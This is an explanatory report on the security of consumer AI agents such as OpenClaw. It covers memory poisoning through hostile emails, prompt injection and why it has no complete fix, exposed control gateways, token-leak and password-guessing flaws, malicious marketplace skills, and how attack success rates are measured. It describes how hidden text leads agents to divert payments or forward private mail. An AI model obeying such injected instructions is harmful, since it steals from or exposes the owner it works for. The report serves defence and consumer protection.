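In memory poisoning, hostile text causes the agent to save a false or harmful note, which it loads in later sessions. For example, an email might trick the agent into saving the attacker's bank account as the landlord's new one. When the owner asks the agent to pay the rent two weeks later, it sends the money to the attacker.

This is harder to detect than an immediate theft. The owner would probably start by checking what the agent read on the day of the payment, and would find only a genuine request and the agent's own notes. The note might be written in the agent's usual style, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Deleting the original email wouldn't remove the note. Software that scans incoming messages for suspicious commands might also miss the email, because a change of bank details is an ordinary message from a landlord.

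Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (January 2026) criticised how OpenClaw stored its memory. The agent kept text from web pages, add-ons and its owner in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of how far to trust each item. An instruction in a forwarded "Good morning" message could therefore still influence the agent a week later. An attacker could also send an instruction in several harmless-looking pieces for the agent to combine later. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and was analysing the design, not reporting an attack. Its criticism of the missing trust records is still sound, because without a record of where each note came from, the agent can't treat a stranger's note more cautiously than its owner's.

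Jin and colleagues warn that stored text can carry an attack from one session, chat channel or user to another. In a family that shares one agent, a message that a teenager forwards could therefore affect what the agent later does for a parent.

Hostile text can also persist outside the agent's memory. The Gemini invitations stayed in the victim's calendar, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that each new question about the calendar could set off the attack again, though not reliably. So after an attack, the owner should delete the original invitation, email or file and also clear the agent's notes.

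### Why no complete fix exists

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and have the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a *parameterised query*. They write the command in advance with a blank for the visitor's text, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as data, so even an attack that nobody has thought of yet can't turn it into a command.

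Language models have no equivalent of the blank, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, without separating instructions from data. Developers can mark outside text as data, scan it for attacks, or train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions. David C sees all three as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

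Willison particularly distrusts filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. In January 2025 he argued that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", since attackers will look for the remaining 1% and need only one success to steal the data. That is too strong for a household that faces only crude, mass-produced attacks, where a 99% filter would prevent a lot of harm, but it is much closer to the truth for someone targeted by a determined attacker.

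The companies that sell agents also say they haven't solved the problem. The legal-research site LLRX quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection "remains an open challenge for agent security", which the company expects to work on for years. LLRX also quotes a warning about Anthropic's Cowork agent that the chance of an attack is "still non-zero". Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, writes that this isn't a problem one solves and then moves on from. These admissions are more credible because the companies have a commercial interest in reassuring customers.

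A fix may still be possible. David C describes current models, and says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. A future design might keep instructions and data apart, or models may become so hard to fool that the remaining risk hardly matters for everyday tasks. But no agent available to consumers today has an equivalent of the parameterised query. Even with a reliable fix available, SQL injection attacks peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because so many sites had gone online without protection. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build AI into most of their software.

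### Containing an attack

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. If developers can't stop the model from being tricked, they can limit what it can do by using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Examples include spending caps, read-only connectors, and removing one part of the lethal trifecta.

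David C also reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A random sender can't search the owner's mailbox, so an agent shouldn't be able to search it while reading that sender's email.

The rule works well for summarising mail, but it would have stopped the dentist request once the agent had read the clinic's email, because the clinic had no right to use the owner's password. Like the Rule of Two, it therefore makes many useful tasks depend on the owner's approval. David C accepts that some risk will remain, and writes that a system that can't tolerate it may not be a good use for a language model.

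Containment also doesn't stop an agent from misinforming its owner. The fake DeBank page contained instructions to rank the page as the top source for DeBank searches. An agent with no accounts and no ability to pay could still recommend it, and the owner might then enter a password there.

### What is known about real attacks in 2026

People are planting hostile text for AI systems on the public web, and criminals are selling tools to produce more of it. The 2026 reports described here mainly count web pages and attempts, and none identifies a consumer who lost money or data because a personal agent followed a criminal's injected instructions.

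In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. Google's researchers looked for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to guide AI summaries or keep AI systems away. A small number were written to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the number of pages behind that percentage. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search of public pages can't find hostile emails or calendar invitations.

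Unit 42's March report, which draws on the security company's own monitoring, is more alarming. Unit 42 found pages with instructions to send $5,000 to an attacker's account, buy running shoes, make a donation or delete a database. But it graded severity by the attacker's intent because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. It therefore rated a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database "critical", while Google considered a similar attempt to delete files unlikely to work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers a smaller collection from the security company Forcepoint. That collection also consists of hostile text found on websites rather than reports of victims.

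Adding up the attacks in such reports would count some of them twice. For example, the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake software licence.

Zscaler's evidence comes closest to observed crime, because somebody built a network of scam pages that could take real payments. The cryptocurrency wallet on the licence page had received larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that this money may have come from earlier scams. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it. Zscaler reports no agent that paid outside its own test, yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses.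 An incident count based on the database would therefore include a loss that Zscaler didn't establish.

In July 2026, Proofpoint reported that sellers on criminal forums were advertising tools that put prompt injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One tool's invitation appeared in a test calendar without anyone accepting it. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the tools work, and Proofpoint doubts that an agent would obey the hidden line in one of the PDFs. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research rather than observed attacks. It speculates that criminals have had little reason to change methods because deceiving people directly still works so well.

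The security company Check Point recorded the steepest increase. Its detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). A detection is an attempt that the company's software flagged, whether or not it would have worked. Some may be false alarms, since Google found that simple searches for such attacks mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. Part of the rise could also come from agents reading more outside text, though a fivefold rise in two months is hard to dismiss as noise.

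The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary purchase or email from the owner's account. All these counts also predate Muse and Dots, which have given criminals millions more agents to target, many with access to email and a way to pay.

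## Flaws in the agent's software, add-ons and installation

Besides misleading the model through prompt injection, an attacker can exploit ordinary weaknesses in the software around it, in its add-ons or in the way its owner installed it. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts reported OpenClaw problems into standard categories of software weakness. Access problems, such as weak logins and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3% of the reports. Exposure made up 18.4%, injection of all kinds 16.7%, and the running of untrusted code, including skills, 11.7%. These shares don't show which kind of problem does the most harm, but they suggest that an owner who worries only about hostile emails is overlooking most of the reported problems.

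### Control pages open to the internet

The owner of an OpenClaw agent manages it through a control page in a web browser. The page connects to the *gateway*, the central process that handles logins, stores settings and passes commands to the agent. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that the gateway is meant to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, and that owners who want to reach it from elsewhere should use an encrypted tunnel. An installation is *exposed* when anyone on the internet can reach its gateway.

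Some owners deliberately open OpenClaw to outside connections. According to *ASTELD* (2026), others open it by running it on a cloud server or by misconfiguring Docker, a tool that packages a program in a self-contained "container". The sources disagree about the default setting. Techzine reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw listens on every network connection by default. OpenClaw's *Security*, part of the developers' documentation, describes an ordinary installation as local and only the container version as open by default. These sources may be describing different versions or ways of installing it, so an owner should check the setting.

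A stranger who gets past the login can use everything on the owner's access list. The US research organisation MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January 2026. The researcher could read credentials for connected apps in the settings file and give the agent instructions through its chat window, which led to full administrator control. The agent treated the researcher as its owner, so no hostile email was needed.

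Estimates of how many installations are exposed vary enormously. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, gives a low estimate. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) includes two of the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Reported by | How they were counted |
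|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Over 1,800 | OECD | Not stated |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Title of the control page |
| Early February | 24,034, then 40,214 | Techzine, from SecurityScorecard | Page title, then the page's icon |
| Later in February | 135,000 | CyberDesserts, from SecurityScorecard | Technical "fingerprint" of the software |
| Late March | Over 500,000 | *ASTELD* | "Live checks" of internet-facing installations |
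| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, from Censys | Fingerprint, with a response confirmed that day or the day before |

The counts differ partly because the number of installations was growing and partly because the search methods differed. Censys's count rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Censys searched for page titles containing the program's two earlier names, so it would have missed any page already retitled "OpenClaw". SecurityScorecard's total rose by two thirds when it searched by icon instead of title, although new installations were also appearing while it counted.

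The counts also use different units. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so a count of addresses would have been much lower. "Exposed" can mean anything from a page that responds to one that lets a stranger in, as the security company Penligent points out. Most of the pages Censys found in January still required a token, a long secret code that works like a password. These totals therefore don't show how many agents were hijacked.

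The evidence doesn't show whether exposure was rising or falling. CyberDesserts concluded that it fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, but this compares SecurityScorecard's figure with one from Censys. Censys' own figures tripled between January and March, but Censys had changed its method, so that comparison is unreliable too. Another count from the same week was eight times as high.

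Owners can check whether their own installation is exposed to the internet. The simplest test is to turn off a phone's Wi-Fi and try to open the control page at the public address of the home network or rented server. If it loads, strangers can reach it too. OpenClaw also has a built-in security audit that checks for this and other unsafe settings. It is better to check before signs of an intrusion appear, because an intruder who only reads files leaves little to notice. Messages the owner didn't send or a sudden rise in the bill for the model would be late signs.

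After closing an exposed page, the owner should also replace every credential the agent held, since a visitor may have copied them.

### Keys kept in ordinary files

An agent needs access to its credentials to work while its owner is away. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that OpenClaw keeps the keys for its model providers in configuration files, where anyone who can open the files can take them. A thief could run up charges in the owner's name. Techzine describes a separate folder holding keys and tokens for other services. A stolen token can be worse than a stolen password, because it may work without the second login check.

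The owner can check for this weakness with the security audit, which reports configuration files that other accounts on the computer can read. This helps on a shared machine but does much less against a malicious program running under the owner's account, which can usually open any file the owner can. The Alliance recommends keeping credentials in the operating system's keychain (its encrypted password store) where possible. Checking backups also helps, since a copy of the agent's folder in a cloud drive contains the credentials too.

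Some skills ask for credentials that no add-on should have. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted more than 127 skills that request private keys or passwords, including cryptocurrency wallet keys and password-manager master passwords. A master password opens every account in the manager, so once a skill has it, restricting the skill's other access does little. It is better to give the agent a separate key with narrow permissions and a spending limit, which the owner can cancel without affecting anything else.

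### Web pages that could take over the agent

In February 2026, two security companies reported that an owner could lose control of OpenClaw just by visiting a malicious web page. They described different flaws, which some news coverage confused.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) came out on 1 February. (A CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw.) A link could make OpenClaw's control page connect to an attacker's server, and the page would send along the owner's login token without asking. The attacker could use the token even against an agent that wasn't exposed to the internet, because the owner's own browser could relay the commands.

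The token carried administrator rights, which depthfirst's researcher used to turn off approval prompts and move commands out of the sandbox. An administrator could change both safeguards, so neither offered any protection against an attacker who had the token. An assessor shouldn't count such safeguards as separate barriers, unlike a spending cap set at the bank, which an attacker who controls the agent can't change.

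Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw checked passwords. OpenClaw limited wrong guesses from other computers but not from the computer it ran on. A web page open in the owner's browser counted as local, so it could try hundreds of passwords a second. After a correct guess, OpenClaw's gateway accepted the attacker as a trusted device without asking the owner. Oasis took over an agent this way in a demonstration, and nothing on the screen would have alerted its owner.

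Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* gives the password flaw that Oasis found the number CVE-2026-25253, but that number belongs to the token leak that depthfirst reported. The Oasis flaw is CVE-2026-32025. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, matches Oasis's description and lists the same fixed version. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues flaws, credits the discovery to "luz-oasis". Because of the mix-up, an owner who had updated after depthfirst's report could wrongly think that the Oasis flaw was already fixed.

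| | Token leak | Password guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Number | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-32025 |
| Reported by | depthfirst, 1 February | Oasis Security, 26 February |
| What failed | The control page sent the token to an unapproved server | Local password guesses had no limit |
| Affected versions | Up to 2026.1.24-1 | All before 2026.2.25 |
| Fix | The owner must confirm a new gateway address | Update released within 24 hours of the report |

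Oasis calls OpenClaw "trivially vulnerable" to hijacking from any website. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) describes the flaw as "serious, but conditional", because the attack worked only if the owner used a password and the attacker guessed it. Oasis says a common password would have been guessed in under a second. But at 500 guesses a second, trying every 12-character combination of lower-case letters and digits would take about 300 million years. A long random password or token therefore largely protected the owner from this flaw, though not from the token leak.

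Both companies demonstrated attacks on test installations, and neither reported a victim. An owner can check for the flaws by comparing the installed version with the version that fixed them. Anyone who ran an affected version should replace the gateway token or password and remove any paired device they don't recognise.

### What a skill can do, and who writes it

Updating OpenClaw doesn't make its skills safe. Most skills come from other users through ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. This creates a *supply-chain* problem, in which owners depend on code from strangers and an attacker can reach many owners by getting one malicious package into the marketplace.

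The scripts in an OpenClaw skill can use the agent's own access to files and the internet, whereas a phone app usually has to ask before it opens the camera or the contacts. A skill can also do harm without any code, because the model reads its instructions. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a malicious skill that silently replaced a legitimate function, so that a user who made an ordinary request got a result the attacker had chosen.

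Malicious skills spread mostly by looking useful. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that 14 fake skills had appeared on ClawHub within days, posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. Cryptocurrency is a good target for thieves because its owners keep valuable keys on their computers and usually can't reverse a payment. Other fakes posed as productivity tools. Many installed *infostealers*, programs that search a computer for passwords, keys and login sessions and send them to a criminal.

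People found more malicious skills as they looked harder. Bitdoze, a guide for people who run their own servers, reports that one February attack accounted for 341 of 2,857 audited skills, or 12%. Later that month, Oasis reported more than 1,000 malicious skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new ones in late June, including two infostealers for Macs. These figures don't show how likely a particular owner was to have installed a malicious skill, because a few popular skills may account for most installations.

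Download counts aren't a reliable guide to a skill's safety either. Hunto AI (2026) describes researchers who uploaded a harmless test skill and artificially raised its download count above 4,000. An attacker could do the same to make a new skill look well tested.

### Careless skills and malicious ones

Reports on OpenClaw often cite a finding that about 26% of agent skills have a security weakness. Wang and colleagues credit the figure to Cisco and give the sample as roughly 31,000 publicly available skills. Deng and colleagues credit it to an audit by Liu and colleagues. Both are probably citing the same study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The sample seems to cover agent skills in general, so the share on ClawHub could be higher or lower.

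The audit counted every skill with at least one vulnerability, whether or not its author meant harm. Deng and colleagues cite the same audit as evidence that some legitimate skills mishandle settings and expose keys while running. A skill whose programmer carelessly wrote a key into a log file therefore counts toward the 26%, so the figure is not the share of skills designed to steal from users.

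Studies also differ in what they count as a weakness. According to CyberDesserts, the security company Snyk found prompt-injection risk in 36% of available skills. That is higher than the other study's figure for all kinds of weakness combined, so the two studies must have used different samples or definitions.

An owner should respond differently to a carelessly written skill than to a malicious one. A carelessly written skill may be safe to keep once it is updated or given a key with very limited permissions. Removing a malicious skill isn't enough, because the program it installed may still be running and the credentials may already be stolen. The owner should disconnect the computer from the internet, replace the credentials from another device and, if the malware is an infostealer, consider reinstalling the operating system.

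It isn't always possible to tell whether a skill is malicious or carelessly made. Cyera found 179 skills that download unsigned, password-protected programs from code-sharing sites. An unsigned program has no proof of who made it, and a password can keep a scanner from looking inside. Some of these skills' developers may just be sloppy, but the owner can't safely run the programs to find out.

### What marketplace screening misses

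OpenClaw has partnered with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, to scan skills on ClawHub. *The Moltbot Phenomenon* argues that these scans catch known patterns in code but not hostile instructions in a harmless-looking description. This gap is serious because the same instruction, such as one telling the agent to send a file somewhere, can be an attack in one skill and the purpose of another. A scan also doesn't cover programs that the skill downloads later.

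Screening also flags safe skills by mistake. OpenClaw's developers report closing more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged. These figures don't give an error rate, because authors whose skills were correctly flagged have less reason to appeal. But users who see frequent false alarms learn to ignore warnings, much as they do with frequent approval prompts. The developers write that "you do not secure marketplaces once", and they treat screening as ongoing work.

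Before installing a skill, an owner should read its instructions and check which credentials it requests. A request for a master password, or to download a separate program from an unfamiliar site, is reason enough not to install it. Someone who can't judge a skill's files is better off with few skills or none. A malicious skill may work as advertised, so good results don't show that a skill is safe.

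### The developers' replies and the 2026 fixes

OpenClaw's developers fix reported flaws quickly, but they don't consider everything critics object to a flaw. According to their documentation, the agent runs commands on a single trusted user's computer without approval prompts unless the user tightens the setting. They call this "intentional UX" (user experience), not a vulnerability in itself. In February, however, depthfirst described prompts before dangerous commands as the default, so owners can't assume they are on.

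The developers' position is consistent with their design of OpenClaw for one trusted person. They advise anyone who needs to protect users from one another to run separate gateways under separate computer accounts or on separate machines. This boundary is reasonable for a programmer working alone but poorly suited to a family that shares one agent.

According to SecurityWeek, Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, and OpenClaw began moving to a foundation with OpenAI's financial and technical support. The project released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) lists better handling of stored secrets and stronger isolation among the release's main changes.

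In September, OpenClaw published the results of an audit that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out as part of an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the announcement, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed all those that needed action. One recurring problem was that permissions didn't carry over correctly from step to step in a long request. The audit also showed that withdrawing a permission must affect tasks already under way, which is another reason to end the program itself in an emergency.

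Bitdoze counts 300 published security advisories since February, and version 2026.8.1 alone fixed 153 of them. The number of advisories also depends on how many people are searching for flaws and how openly the developers report them, so a high count doesn't prove that a program is unusually unsafe. But an installation that hasn't been updated since the spring has many publicly documented weaknesses.

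For an owner who runs the security audit and gets many warnings, OpenClaw's documentation suggests an order for dealing with them:

1. Restrict who can message an agent that has tools, then limit the tools.
2. Close any access from the public internet immediately.
3. Close remote access to the agent's browser.
4. Make sure other accounts can't read its settings and credentials.
5. Remove add-ons that the owner doesn't explicitly trust.
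6. Choose a recent model that is harder to mislead.

The model comes last on this list. A better model may resist more hostile emails, but it can't stop strangers from logging in as the owner through a flawed gateway.

### Self-hosted and hosted agents compared

The maker of a hosted agent can fix a flaw for every user at once. Even if OpenClaw's developers release a fix within a day, it doesn't protect owners until they install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. This favours hosted agents for most households, since few people will check for updates every week. People who use hosted agents also have no gateway to expose by accident.

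Self-hosting gives the owner more control over data because credentials and memory stay on a machine the owner chooses. But the agent still sends much of what it reads to the company that runs the model, unless the model also runs on the owner's hardware. Many self-hosted agents also run on cloud companies' servers rather than at home; about half of the exposed installations in the March Censys data were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. With Muse or Dots, the maker runs the agent's computer and stores its notes, so the owner depends on the maker's security and on its rules for deleting data and for employees' access to it.

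One flaw can affect many people, whether they install an agent themselves or use a hosted one. Every OpenClaw installation on an old version shares the same weakness, but an attacker still has to reach each one, by finding an exposed gateway or luring the owner to a web page. A break-in to a hosted service's central systems could expose millions of mailboxes at once. Giving each user a separate virtual machine reduces that risk, as long as the systems that manage the machines stay secure. Hosted agents therefore make small, scattered break-ins less likely but leave a remote chance of a very large one.

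Outsiders can also examine OpenClaw's code, and its flaws appear in public databases. The maker of a hosted agent can fix a flaw without telling anyone, so a short list of known flaws is weaker evidence of safety for Muse or Dots than for OpenClaw. A hosted agent with permission to work on its owner's laptop has some of the disadvantages of both hosted and locally run agents, because a failure at the maker could reach the files on that laptop.

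A self-hosted agent with few skills and a closed gateway can be a sound choice for someone who enjoys maintaining a computer and installs updates promptly. Someone who doesn't want to maintain an agent after setting it up is usually safer with a hosted one, connected to as few accounts as possible.

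## Measuring how often attacks succeed

An owner can check OpenClaw for a known software flaw by comparing version numbers. Prompt injection has no such check, because a model may ignore the instructions in a hostile email nine times and follow them the tenth. Testers therefore attack an agent many times and count how often the attack works. Published attack success rates range from zero to more than 90%, largely because the tests differ.

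### How testers build an injection test

A tester could turn the dentist request into an injection test like this:

1. The tester fills a mailbox with invented messages and gives the agent an ordinary task, such as moving the appointment.
2. The tester plants an attack, here an email with instructions to forward the owner's bank messages.
3. The tester decides in advance what counts as success for the attacker, for example that a bank message reaches the outside address. A program can check the outgoing mail for this. When the outcome is less clear-cut, testers often have a second language model judge the record of the run.
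4. The tester repeats the run, because a model's output can vary even when its input doesn't, and then tries other tasks and attacks.
5. The tester also records whether the agent moved the appointment, both with and without the hostile email in the mailbox.

The last step is to score the agent's usefulness separately, because an agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of 0% but couldn't do tasks that require reading email.

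Two benchmarks (standard sets of tests) from 2024 helped establish this pattern. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, had 1,054 cases with an attack hidden in a tool's output, and an agent built on GPT-4 followed the hostile instructions in about 24% of them. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, gave agents 97 realistic tasks in settings such as email and banking, and scored both how well they did the tasks and how well they resisted attacks. Many early tests are now too easy for newer models. OpenAI, for example, has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly everything in them right.

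Developers also report their results in different units. A *per-attempt* rate is the share of individual attacks that worked. A *per-scenario* rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt worked, so it is usually higher when the attacker gets several tries. Some developers instead publish a robustness score, which is the share of attacks that failed, so a robustness of 99% means an attack success rate of 1%.

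### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt works. The agent resists a single attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it resists all *n* of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives the 63% from the earlier example of a hundred hostile emails. With p = 0.1%, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

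Attempts are independent if the result of one has no bearing on the next. Published results for two of Anthropic's Claude models don't fit the assumption of independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen.

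| Test | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 1 | | 17.8% |
| | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

At 17.8% per attempt, the formula reaches 78.6% after only eight attempts. The measured rate was no higher than that after 200.

The likely reason is that an average hides large differences between situations. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working in half of all situations and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true figure is 43%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many attempts the attacker makes.

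The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it tends to overstate the danger from someone who keeps resending similar attacks. It tends to understate the danger from someone who studies the agent and learns from each failure, because each new attempt is more likely to work. Anyone can install OpenClaw or open an account with a hosted agent and practise there, so the first email a victim receives may be the attacker's five-hundredth version.

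### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that attack success rates can rise sharply when attackers adapt to the defence. It tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, typically after testing them against a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated attacker. The paper's attackers tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding its successes) and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

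The study is strong evidence against trusting a defence that has been tested only against old attacks. It is weaker evidence about a complete product, because it tested ways of keeping a model from obeying an attacker, and a product may also have protections that still work after the model has obeyed, such as a spending cap at the bank.

OpenAI has since trained its own adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its other models (*GPT-Red*, 2026). It did so partly because those models had already reached near-perfect scores on commonly used tests. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks in training so that new models learn to resist them.

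### Results for current hosted agents and models

OpenAI tested Dots with a version of GPT-Red and published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. In the first test, each run sent a Dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks meant to make it do things like disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. The attacker knew which tools the Dot had and when it was supposed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks in 100 completed runs, which included 16,600 attack emails in total.

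Few real mailboxes have hostile messages making up a third of their contents, and seeing so many attacks together might make an agent more cautious. The second test avoided this problem. GPT-Red rewrote a single email after each failure, using the Dot's responses, and tried each new version on a Dot with no memory of the earlier ones. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 of these chains of rewrites, and again none succeeded.

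These results are unusually relevant to consumers because they cover an actual product and include an adaptive attacker. But OpenAI had trained the Dots' underlying model against the GPT-Red approach, so it had already encountered this kind of attacker. OpenAI also doesn't report how well the Dots handled the 334 harmless emails in each run, so it is unclear how much their caution interfered with ordinary email tasks.

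Attacks from outside OpenAI succeeded more often. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with, on a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from its 2026 attack arenas. With safeguards on and 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, 0.21% of attacks worked. By the formula, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time at that rate, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist.

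VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments. Anthropic's safeguards cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%. They helped much less with Opus 4.6 in the computer-use test, where an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time.

| Agent or model | Attacker | Safeguards | Success rate |
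|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, many emails | Automated, 16,600 attack emails | Confirmation rules on | 0 |
| Dots, one email rewritten | Adaptive, 2,638 attempts | Confirmation rules on | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Fixed set, 15 attempts per scenario | On | 8.5% per scenario |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Repeated attempts | Off | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Repeated attempts | On | 0.5% per attempt |
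| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |

The Claude figures count how often an attacker tried, which doesn't show how much the attacker learned between tries.

Later Claude models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That looks better than GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%, but the two companies may not have used the same attacks or comparable safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, with production safeguards off. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests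 less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model that is good at ignoring hidden instructions from strangers can still be too willing to help a malicious user.

Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard from May 2026, lists a 29.6% attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of the five models listed, at 10.7%. These rates are for models tested by themselves, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed against Google's finished products. None of the tests above covers Meta's Muse, and other companies' results may not apply to it.

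### The 57% figure for OpenClaw

*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (February 2026) reports that OpenClaw had 57% robustness to prompt injection. Clawdbot is one of the program's earlier names. The audit ran 34 test cases across six kinds of risk and examined the full record of each run, including the steps the agent took. A small language model built for the purpose labelled each record safe or unsafe, and the auditors used a second procedure alongside it. OpenClaw passed 58.9% of the tests overall and 50% in a category called "unexpected results", where an open-ended goal could lead it to do more than the user wanted.

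OpenClaw's 57% score is a very rough estimate. With 34 cases in six categories, the average category has fewer than six cases, and 57% matches passing four out of seven. If so, the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 84%. The auditors also attribute the weak score partly to well-packaged jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure hostile emails and web pages alone. The audit shows that OpenClaw failed several tests that a careful owner would want it to pass, but not that 43% of hostile emails would succeed.

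*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) is a larger study, with 205 test cases, that ran OpenClaw with two models. With Kimi K2.5, four of 14 attempts to steal credentials and six of 28 attempts to evade defences succeeded. With GPT-5.4 mini, none of the 12 attempts to run hostile code succeeded. With either model, OpenClaw was weak at the stage where it takes in outside text, which prompt injection exploits, and the stage where it updates its stored state, which memory poisoning exploits.

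Jin and colleagues cite another study, in which OpenClaw's built-in defences stopped 17% of attacks. The difference between 17% and 57% probably comes more from the choice of attacks than from any change in the program. OpenClaw has no single attack success rate, because each owner chooses the model, the skills and the settings.

### What zero successes can show

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, so they call this the *rule of three*.

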